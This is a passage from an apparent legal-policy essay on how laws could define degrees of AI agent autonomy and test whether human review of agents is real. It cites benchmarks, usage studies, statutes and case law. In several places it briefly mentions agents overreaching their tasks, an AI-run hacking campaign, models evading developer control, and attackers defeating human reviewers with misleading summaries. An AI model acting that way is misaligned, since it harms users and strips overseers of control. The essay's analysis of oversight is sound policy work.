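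The scale from Interface is open to the same criticism, because it combines the scope of the agent's tasks, the user's control and the agent's access to outside tools in one number. A program that trades a single stock all day without consulting anyone belongs at the bottom of the scale for scope but at the top for independence.

The SAE levels of driving automation mostly avoid ranking systems arbitrarily because they cover only driving, where the most important question is whether the human or the system is watching the road. This suggests that a scale can be useful in law if it applies to a single function. A scale for "AI agents" in general covers tasks as different as booking restaurants and transferring money, so it will rank some pairs of systems arbitrarily.

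### What a system could do, may do and does

Even for one function, autonomy can refer to what a system is able to do alone, what it is permitted to do alone, or what it actually does alone. A bank clerk might be able to judge a $1 million loan, have authority to approve loans up to $10,000, and in practice pass anything above $5,000 to a manager. For an AI agent, tests before release can measure ability, settings and credentials determine permission, and only records of use show what the agent does alone in practice.

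Proposals for measuring autonomy tend to shift from one sense of the word to another. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, which is close to what the agent is permitted to do alone. But their test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. It first runs the agent with no human help. An agent that passes is rated level 5, and one that fails gets a little more help in each round until it passes. An incompetent agent that never asks for anything would fail the early rounds and be rated low in autonomy, which is backwards for a safety rule because that agent might delete the wrong files without consulting anyone.

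The best-known measure of what AI systems could do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers pay skilled professionals to do software tasks and record how long they take. They then run each model six times on every task and fit a curve to its success rate. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

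In a simplified version of that curve, the chance of success is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *t* is the time a human expert needs and *h* is the model's horizon. With a 40-hour horizon, a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A law that used time horizons would therefore have to specify a success rate as well as a number of hours.

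METR's newest estimates appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks whose answers a computer could not check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

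METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and METR explicitly warns against reading it as how long the agent works unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. An agent that stops for approval after every step has the same horizon as it would without stopping, as long as every step is approved.

### How people use agents

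Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence on what agents do in practice, drawn from two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The second consists of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions, and had Claude classify each one from its context.

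The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the growth in turn length was among the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined office work.

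People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run with full auto-approval, without approving individual actions, in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

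Among the tool calls from customers' agents, 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73 percent is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. Some human involvement was present in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, where people can test the result and undo most mistakes, so the share of irreversible calls might be quite different in a hospital or a bank.

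Anthropic also had Claude score the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A threshold based on autonomy alone could therefore cover the routine checks but miss the riskier retrieval of medical records. Some actions scored high on both, including attempts to hide code that steals access keys (8.0 for autonomy, 6.0 for risk), though Anthropic believes many of these were security tests.

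The study compares its longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take humans nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures elapsed time and the second measures task difficulty. METR's agents also work without interruption and with nothing real at stake, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the agent asks a question. Anthropic still concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle.

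The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. A model that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which is almost exactly as long as the longest turns. Speed alone could therefore explain the gap. Anthropic has better evidence in the smoothness of the increase. If capability alone were responsible, new models should have produced jumps. This suggests that users' trust and product changes also affected how long the agent ran.

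A rule-maker can't establish how autonomous an AI agent will be in use by testing the model before release, because that also depends on the user and the product. But the developer and deployer can set the agent's permissions in advance, which determine the accounts it can reach, how much it can spend and what it must ask about.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose an online shop uses the same AI model in three ways. In the first, the model suggests lines of code to a programmer. In the second, it acts as an agent, fixing the shop's website on a test server, and a person must click to approve every command. In the third, it works overnight on the live website with the shop's payment credentials, so it can order more storage or pay a supplier. The table scores each arrangement on five properties, from 0 (little reason for concern) to 3 (a lot).

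| | Code suggester | Agent needing approval | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0: the programmer accepts or ignores each line | 1: acts only after a click | 3: does whatever its credentials allow |
| Time between checks | 0: seconds | 0: one action | 3: eight hours |
| Range of actions | 0: text in an editor | 1: files and commands on a test server | 3: live website, email, payments |
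| Reversibility | 0: delete the line | 1: backups restore most files | 3: payments and emails are hard to take back |
| Ease of stopping | 0: ignore it | 1: refuse the next step | 2: notice the problem, then cancel the credentials |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The three columns differ only in how the model is deployed. Its METR time horizon and the computing power used to train it are the same in all three.

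The second column also shows how labels can mislead. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user of a level 4 agent is an "approver", but the agent asks only about obstacles and consequential steps. They regard an agent that needs its user to click "approve" before every command as having low autonomy. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that same arrangement is level 5 out of 10. A statute that used the word "approver" without the definition could put this agent in the wrong class.

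Time between checks matters because mistakes accumulate. If the overnight agent takes 60 actions an hour and gets one in a hundred wrong, it will make about five mistakes in the eight hours before anyone looks. With a check every ten minutes, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes between checks. At the 0.8 percent rate in Anthropic's sample, about four of the night's 480 actions would be irreversible, and an agent with payment credentials would probably take more. These figures assume mistakes are independent, but an agent that misreads the shop's stock level at midnight may place wrong orders until morning.

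Adding up the scores works for these three cases but not in general. If the approval agent moves from the test server to the live customer database, its range and reversibility scores both rise to 3, for a total of 8. If the overnight agent is confined to the test server and loses its payment credentials, those two scores fall to 1, for a total of 10. The harmless agent now ranks above the dangerous one, even though its authority matters little when it can't reach anything valuable. The properties multiply each other's effects, so a rule that treats them as separate points to be added will make this mistake. It would be better to ask first whether the agent can do something severe or irreversible, and to consider the other properties only if it can.

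### Three ways to turn a degree into a duty

A legislature can set a single cut-off above which a duty applies in full, use a sliding scale on which the duty grows with autonomy, or give an official or a judge a list of factors to weigh. Existing and proposed texts that mention autonomy have mixed these approaches, and they vary a good deal in how much legal effect they give the word.

The EU AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, which must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This threshold is very low. A recital requires only some independence from human involvement, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a system that produces an output by itself from inputs a person typed in. A tool that suggests code therefore qualifies as easily as an agent that works overnight on its own. The Act then assigns most of its heavier duties according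 to what people use the system for, such as hiring or credit scoring, rather than how autonomous it is.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets a cut-off at a high degree of autonomy for some harms. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type. One type is a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, however autonomous the model is. Another is a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A third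 is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The cut-off at "no meaningful" oversight may be too high for its purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which hackers had Claude Code do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If a campaign like that caused $1 billion of damage, a developer could argue that those few decisions were meaningful human intervention and that this part of the definition didn't apply. Yet the harm that autonomy added, through speed and scale, would be nearly the same as if people had made no decisions. A definition based on whether the model carried out most of the attack without approval would cover both cases.

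The European Parliament tried something closer to a sliding scale in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose a law on liability for AI. Under its draft, the operator of a "high-risk" system would have been strictly liable. Whether a system was high-risk depended on the interplay of the severity of the possible harm, its likelihood, the degree of autonomy in the system's decisions, and the manner and context of use. This is a good list because it treats autonomy as one influence on risk, so autonomy need not make a system high-risk if the possible harm is trivial. But the draft also required an annex with an exhaustive list of high-risk systems, so these factors would have guided the people who wrote and updated the annex, and a court would only have had to check whether a system was on it. The Commission never adopted this scheme.

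Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the factors the Commission uses to decide whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and so carries extra duties. They include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the computing power used in training, the number of business users, and the results of evaluations, including evaluations of the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. "Autonomy" here can only mean what a model could do alone, because the Commission is judging the model rather than a particular use of it. The annex doesn't specify how much weight autonomy should have. A simpler test usually comes first. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

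Negligence law already works as a sliding scale, without a statute or any mention of autonomy. Longer gaps between checks raise the expected loss in Learned Hand's formula, which justifies costlier precautions. Suppose each of the overnight agent's mistakes costs the shop's customers $100, and a check every ten minutes would catch them in time. The night's 4.8 expected mistakes would cost $480, so it would be negligent to leave out monitoring that costs $100 a night. The same monitoring would prevent almost no loss from the agent on the test server, so the law wouldn't require it. Courts could use a scale of autonomy in this way to inform the standard of care, as Interface suggests, without giving any one level its own legal effect.

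The form of threshold depends partly on the kind of rule. Damages can vary continuously, and a court can look at records of what the agent did. A license is either granted or refused, so a licensing rule needs a cut-off, though the tests for applicants can become stricter as autonomy increases. Sellers and exporters need a cut-off they can apply from the product's description. Lists of factors suit a regulator with technical staff and time to consult, but they suit small developers badly, because a small developer can't tell in advance which side of the line a product will fall on.

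### Designs and labels just below the line

Any cut-off rewards people for staying just under it. In the United States, hobbyists must register drones that weigh 250 grams or more, and in 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released one that weighed 249 grams. In Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams, DJI sold the same drone with a smaller battery at 199 grams. This is partly the rule working as intended, since a manufacturer can get under the limit only by making the drone lighter, and a lighter drone does less damage when it falls on someone.

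Interface hopes for the same effect with agents. If level 5 agents faced a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to build level 3 or 4 agents that ask before making payments. That is an improvement if the person approving the payment can judge it. But the number of approvals is easier to fake than the weight of a drone. A developer could have the user click once at the start to approve "all necessary steps", or could split the work so that a person approves 500 harmless steps and one dangerous one through identical prompts. Feng and colleagues make a related point about companies' own safety thresholds, which an agent that can earn money entirely alone may cross while a similar agent that needs one click stays below, although the two pose much the same risk.

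Companies can also try to avoid a legal threshold by describing a product differently without changing it. California law defined autonomous technology as having the capability to drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and required a permit to test it on public roads. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. The company argued that the definition didn't cover its cars because they still needed a person to monitor them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved its cars to Arizona and returned the next year with permits.

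Both sides had a plausible reading because the statute did not specify which kind of autonomy it covered. Uber described what its cars did in use, with an employee behind the wheel. The department focused on the technology being tested, whose purpose was to drive without that employee. Labels can also overstate autonomy, as when Tesla sold a feature that needs constant supervision as "Full Self-Driving". A statute should therefore specify whether autonomy means what the product could do, what it is permitted to do or what it does.

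A drafter can make evasion harder in several ways. The most useful is probably to classify a product by the most autonomous setting its user can select, so that an approval step counts only if the user can't switch it off. Claude Code would then count as an agent that runs without approval, whatever its default setting. More than 40 percent of sessions by experienced users ran with full auto-approval, though the test may seem harsh on a developer whose cautious default most newcomers keep. A second method is to count the longest chain of consequential actions between two approvals, which would catch a product that requires only a single click at the start. A third is to combine a numerical threshold with a list of factors, as the AI Act does with computing power and Annex XIII, so that an official can designate a product obviously built to fall just below the threshold.

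A cut-off based on a capability test has a different problem, because the measurement is too rough. Suppose a legislature required a license for models with a METR time horizon above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate is below the threshold, but the top of the interval is about four times the threshold. The interval is wide partly because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

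Measured horizons depend heavily on the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours could then have a true horizon of 7 hours or 37 hours.

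A sliding scale would not avoid this difficulty, because equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Test results can also differ greatly from results at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 percent reliability and found that those extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported from its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't make the extrapolations, which rest on a separate index of general capability, so these ratios are less precise than they look, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a court.

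A threshold based on time horizon would soon be outdated in any case. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. A legislature could set the threshold at ten times the horizon of the best current model, and ordinary commercial products would exceed it by the following year's session. A threshold based on permissions would last longer, because an agent that can pay suppliers without asking for approval can do so whatever its time horizon. The deployer can also check that setting in a minute.

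### Whether a matter of degree can support a line

Some critics would say that all these difficulties arise because autonomy is a matter of degree. In their view, a tool never turns into something else at a particular point, so any line is arbitrary. Two nearly identical products would fall on opposite sides of it, and the law would treat them differently for no good reason.

A legal threshold can be justified even if nothing special happens at that exact point, as with hydrogen peroxide at 12 percent or a driver's reflexes at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent. Edmund Burke observed in 1770 that nobody can mark the boundary between day and night, yet "light and darkness are upon the whole tolerably distinguishable". A threshold is justified if risk generally rises along the scale, people need to know in advance what the law requires, and mistakes near the line do little damage. The last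 condition is usually met because products near the line are similar, so the public loses about as much by exempting a product just below it as it gains by covering one just above.

A legal threshold for autonomy sometimes seems more significant than it is because the word also has a philosophical meaning. Müller distinguishes the autonomy that makes a person morally responsible from technical autonomy, which is relative to human control and comes in degrees. A machine can have a lot of technical autonomy without having any of the moral kind. A legislature can therefore impose duties above some level of technical autonomy without deciding that machines become responsible agents at that level, just as it can set a speed limit without deciding that cars become dangerous at exactly that speed.

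The objection is stronger when it concerns how to combine different measures of autonomy instead of where to set a cutoff on one measure. Any two drivers can be ranked by blood alcohol because it is a single quantity. Autonomy involves several, so the approval agent with a live database and the overnight agent on a test server can't be ranked until someone decides how to weigh time between checks against range of actions. A threshold for autonomy as a whole depends on those weights, and reasonable people will choose different ones.

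A drafter can avoid this by tying the threshold to specific acts rather than to autonomy as a whole. The rule could apply to an agent that can make a payment, delete stored data or release a physical force without a person's prior approval of that particular act, if the harm could exceed a stated amount and nobody could reverse it within a stated time. A deployer can look up each part of this test, and a court can verify it. If the limit were $1,000, for example, and payments became final the same day, the rule would cover the shop's overnight agent but not the code suggester or the approval agent. If the shop capped the agent's spending at $200 a night and held every payment until morning, the agent would fall outside the rule on payments. The shop would have avoided that rule by making the agent safer, much as DJI got under 250 grams by making its drone lighter.

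## Checking whether a human in the loop has real control

A rule that covers only actions taken without prior approval exempts everything a person approves, even what they approve without reading. Many other rules are less strict when a human is in the loop. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in current American proposals for AI in government. Anyone drafting such an exemption needs to know when the person's involvement affects the outcome.

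Suppose the online shop's agent asks an employee to approve a $900 payment to a supplier. To catch fraud or a mistake, she needs information, such as the invoice and the supplier's usual bank details, and enough time to compare them. She needs the competence to recognize a problem and the authority to stop the payment. She also needs an incentive to use that authority, because refusing means writing an explanation and annoying a colleague, while approving takes one click.

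Meeting most of these conditions still doesn't guarantee that a person will check the output. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had legal training, control over every word of the brief, and a professional duty to check it. The judge found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and fined them $5,000. Because such failures are rare, the threat of a penalty may motivate people less than the time they save every day by not checking.

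### How three laws describe a real check

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it gives companies a reason to add an employee who approves every result. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalized in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

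The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

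The judges held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the process in two, and the applicant might get no explanation, since SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would not have one. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on how lenders use the score, and involving a bank employee is not enough to avoid it. The judges did not specify how often a lender must depart from the score to escape the rule.

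The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, rather than prohibit them with exceptions. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A draft from the national governments appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed on their position on the wider package on October 21. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, before the two sides negotiate.

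Under American law, whether medical software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a human can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health care professionals, on four conditions, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers describe their method and data in plain language, report validation results, and tell the professional when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. It also warns against overloading her with information.

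Under the FDA's guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same program predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also added language this year about considering the software's level of automation. The exemption still has a gap. Under the statute, it depends on what the developer intended the software to make possible, so a program can qualify even if busy doctors never open the explanation.

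Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border agencies are sometimes exempt.

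| Condition | GDPR Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines | US clinical software exemption | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All relevant data | The basis for each recommendation | The system's limits and the meaning of its output |
| Time | Not mentioned | Excludes urgent decisions | Not mentioned |
| Competence | Enough to change the decision | A health care professional | Competence and training |
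| Authority | Power to change the decision | Software may not replace or direct the professional's judgment | Power to override and stop the system |
| Incentive | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only awareness of automation bias |

None of these laws gives the supervisor a reason to refuse. Polish job centers had this problem from 2014 to 2019, when they used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The clerks had little time for each person, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors.

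### How well people supervise machines

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize an official's discretion to depart from its advice, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with existing research and concluded that people generally can't provide the supervision the policies expect. Officials defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green also objects that promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm.

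In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military scenario with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course might therefore make a supervisor more likely to over-rely on AI, but the researchers didn't test this, since they only compared people who already differed in knowledge. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake.

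Supervising a machine that is already moving is harder still. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and prompted them to take back control from the automation in non-emergency conditions. The median driver took about 4.5 seconds when watching the road and six seconds when reading, but individual times ranged from two to 26 seconds. At that speed a car travels about 140 meters in 4.5 seconds and 800 meters in 26. Drivers also need time to drive well again after taking the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

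People miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. A supervisor of a good AI agent is in a similar position, since nearly everything she sees is harmless. As an agent improves, the person checking it may therefore get worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

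Approving an agent's actions at least gives people a chance to consider them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones. On average, they took 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

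Some of the overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, and they blocked 68 percent of the other overreaching actions. But the conditions made overreach unusually easy to catch. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, the descriptions were in plain language, and 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone.

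Real prompts are often harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Auto-approval played a part in 80, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a user who approves a command to run a short setup script authorizes all the code in the script, but the prompt doesn't display that code. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often review works.

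Human control is also difficult because it demands attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goals while judging the accuracy, safety and likely consequences of each step. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and eight while watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent. They could skip the recordings to signal disagreement. Supervising the agent helped participants avoid the websites' tricks, but it also strained them and narrowed their attention.

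### One thousand approvals a day

An invented example shows how the conditions trade off against each other. An agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, five of them harmful. If reviewers spend 60 seconds on each action, the work takes about 17 hours a day, or two full-time jobs. They catch 90 percent of the harmful actions, so an average of 0.5 a day get through. If they spend five seconds on each, the work takes 1.4 hours, but they catch only 30 percent, and an average of 3.5 get through. A rule that requires only human approval would treat the two cases as equal, because a human approved every action in both.

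Learned Hand's formula can be used to compare the careful review with the hurried one. At $25 an hour, the careful review costs about $380 more a day and stops three more harmful actions. Choosing the hurried review would therefore be negligent if each harmful action did more than about $127 of damage. But few companies would hire two people to watch an agent they bought to save labor, so the hurried review is more likely unless the law considers more than whether a person clicked to approve each action.

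### Supervision by exception

A company can also let routine actions through and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. In this view, human attention is limited, so it is best to send the reviewer only some of the actions.

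Suppose a filter flags 100 of the 1,000 actions, including 90 percent of the harmful ones. The reviewer spends 60 seconds on each flagged action and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones among them. This takes 1.7 hours and lets through about one harmful action a day, far fewer than the 3.5 that get through the hurried review, for almost the same labor. Even a filter that flagged only a third of the harmful actions would do as well as the hurried review. Careful review of all 1,000 actions would still be safer, but it would take 15 more hours to stop about 0.45 more harmful actions. Under Learned Hand's formula, the extra review would be worth requiring only if each harmful action did more than about $830 of damage.

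Yan's results give this approach modest support. For a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight necessary actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the group that saw every action, and spent 120 seconds. Fewer prompts saved them time but didn't make them noticeably more vigilant. The advantage might be larger over a day of 1,000 actions, but a real filter would also miss some harmful ones.

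Asking users to define the exceptions worked worse. A third group of 35 people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the exact gap is uncertain. But people in all three groups reported a high level of control, so a rule-maker can't rely on supervisors' own impressions.

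The driving experiments suggest that a person who steps in only occasionally needs time to catch up on what has just happened. A payment can be delayed while she does this, but a moving car can't be paused. Supervision by exception is therefore safest where the system can pause without causing harm, and where every irreversible action above a certain size goes to a person whatever the filter recommends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms are already moving past simple approve-or-reject prompts. Amazon's, for example, can hand a proposed action back to a person, who can change the details before it goes ahead. The report also notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down with prompts or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. A filter therefore needs testing against deliberate attacks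 as well as ordinary mistakes.

### Supervisors who take the blame

A nominal supervisor can be useful to a company even if she prevents nothing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

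One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and then returned control to them just when the airspeed readings had failed.

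The criminal case over Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, also fits the description, though less neatly. A self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking during automated driving and had stopped assigning a second employee to each car. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had chosen to depend on one person staying alert through hours in which nothing happened. A civil jury can divide the blame, as one did between Tesla and a driver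 after the death of Naibel Benavides.

Whether a human in the loop has real control affects whether her approval should count as an intervening act. If an employee approves a harmful payment, the agent's developer can argue that she freely chose it, which restores the defense that autonomy seemed to remove. The argument is fair if she saw the invoice and had time to read it. If the developer's prompt hid the bank details, or her employer gave her five seconds to decide, her click is weak evidence that she chose freely. Courts could treat approval as an intervening act only when the party relying on it shows that the employee had a realistic chance to refuse.

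### What a rule could test

A regulator can check some of the conditions from documents. It can read a sample of prompts to see whether they explain consequences, and divide the number of decisions by the reviewers' paid hours. A log with 1,000 approvals in 1.4 hours, about five seconds each, is strong evidence of hurried review. Long decision times are weaker evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a prompt open while doing something else.

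Refusal rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the invented example, the careful reviewer would correctly refuse 4.5 actions a day and the hurried one 1.5. If each also refused ten harmless actions by mistake, their refusal rates would be 1.45 and 1.15 percent. An inspector with only a few days' records could not reliably tell those rates apart. A very low rate might mean that the reviewer approves everything, or that the agent rarely errs. Requiring a minimum rate would do harm, since reviewers could meet it by refusing actions at random. The rate is most informative when other evidence shows that the system often makes mistakes. For example, if banks follow a credit score in almost all cases, that fact is more informative if the score is known to be wrong often.

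Planted errors are a better test. Airport security agencies already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. A company could mix 50 fake harmful actions into a month of an agent's requests, and block them from running if the reviewer approves them. On average, the careful reviewer would catch 45 and the hurried one 15. Reviewing the fakes would take the careful reviewer 50 minutes a month. Wolfe's results suggest that seeing harmful actions more often might also help her notice the real ones. The fakes would have to resemble the agent's actual mistakes. The test should also count harmless actions that the reviewer refuses, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

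Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting the algorithm. The same requirement would suit a licensing rule. An applicant who wants lighter treatment because a human approves each action could run a trial with planted errors, at the speed and workload the reviewer would face in practice. If the reviewer missed most of the errors, the regulator would treat the system as one that acts without approval. The applicant could then qualify by hiring more reviewers, improving its prompts or slowing the agent down.

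## Deciding what to forbid: autonomous weapons

Licensing assumes that a product is acceptable under some conditions. Many governments think certain autonomous weapons are unacceptable under any conditions and want to ban them. Earlier bans, such as those on poison gas and blinding lasers, mostly concern how a weapon injures people. The objection to these autonomous weapons is that they select their own targets, so a ban could cover a self-targeting drone but not a piloted drone with the same warhead. Most governments have already accepted a similar distinction for landmines.

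### Mines that the victim sets off

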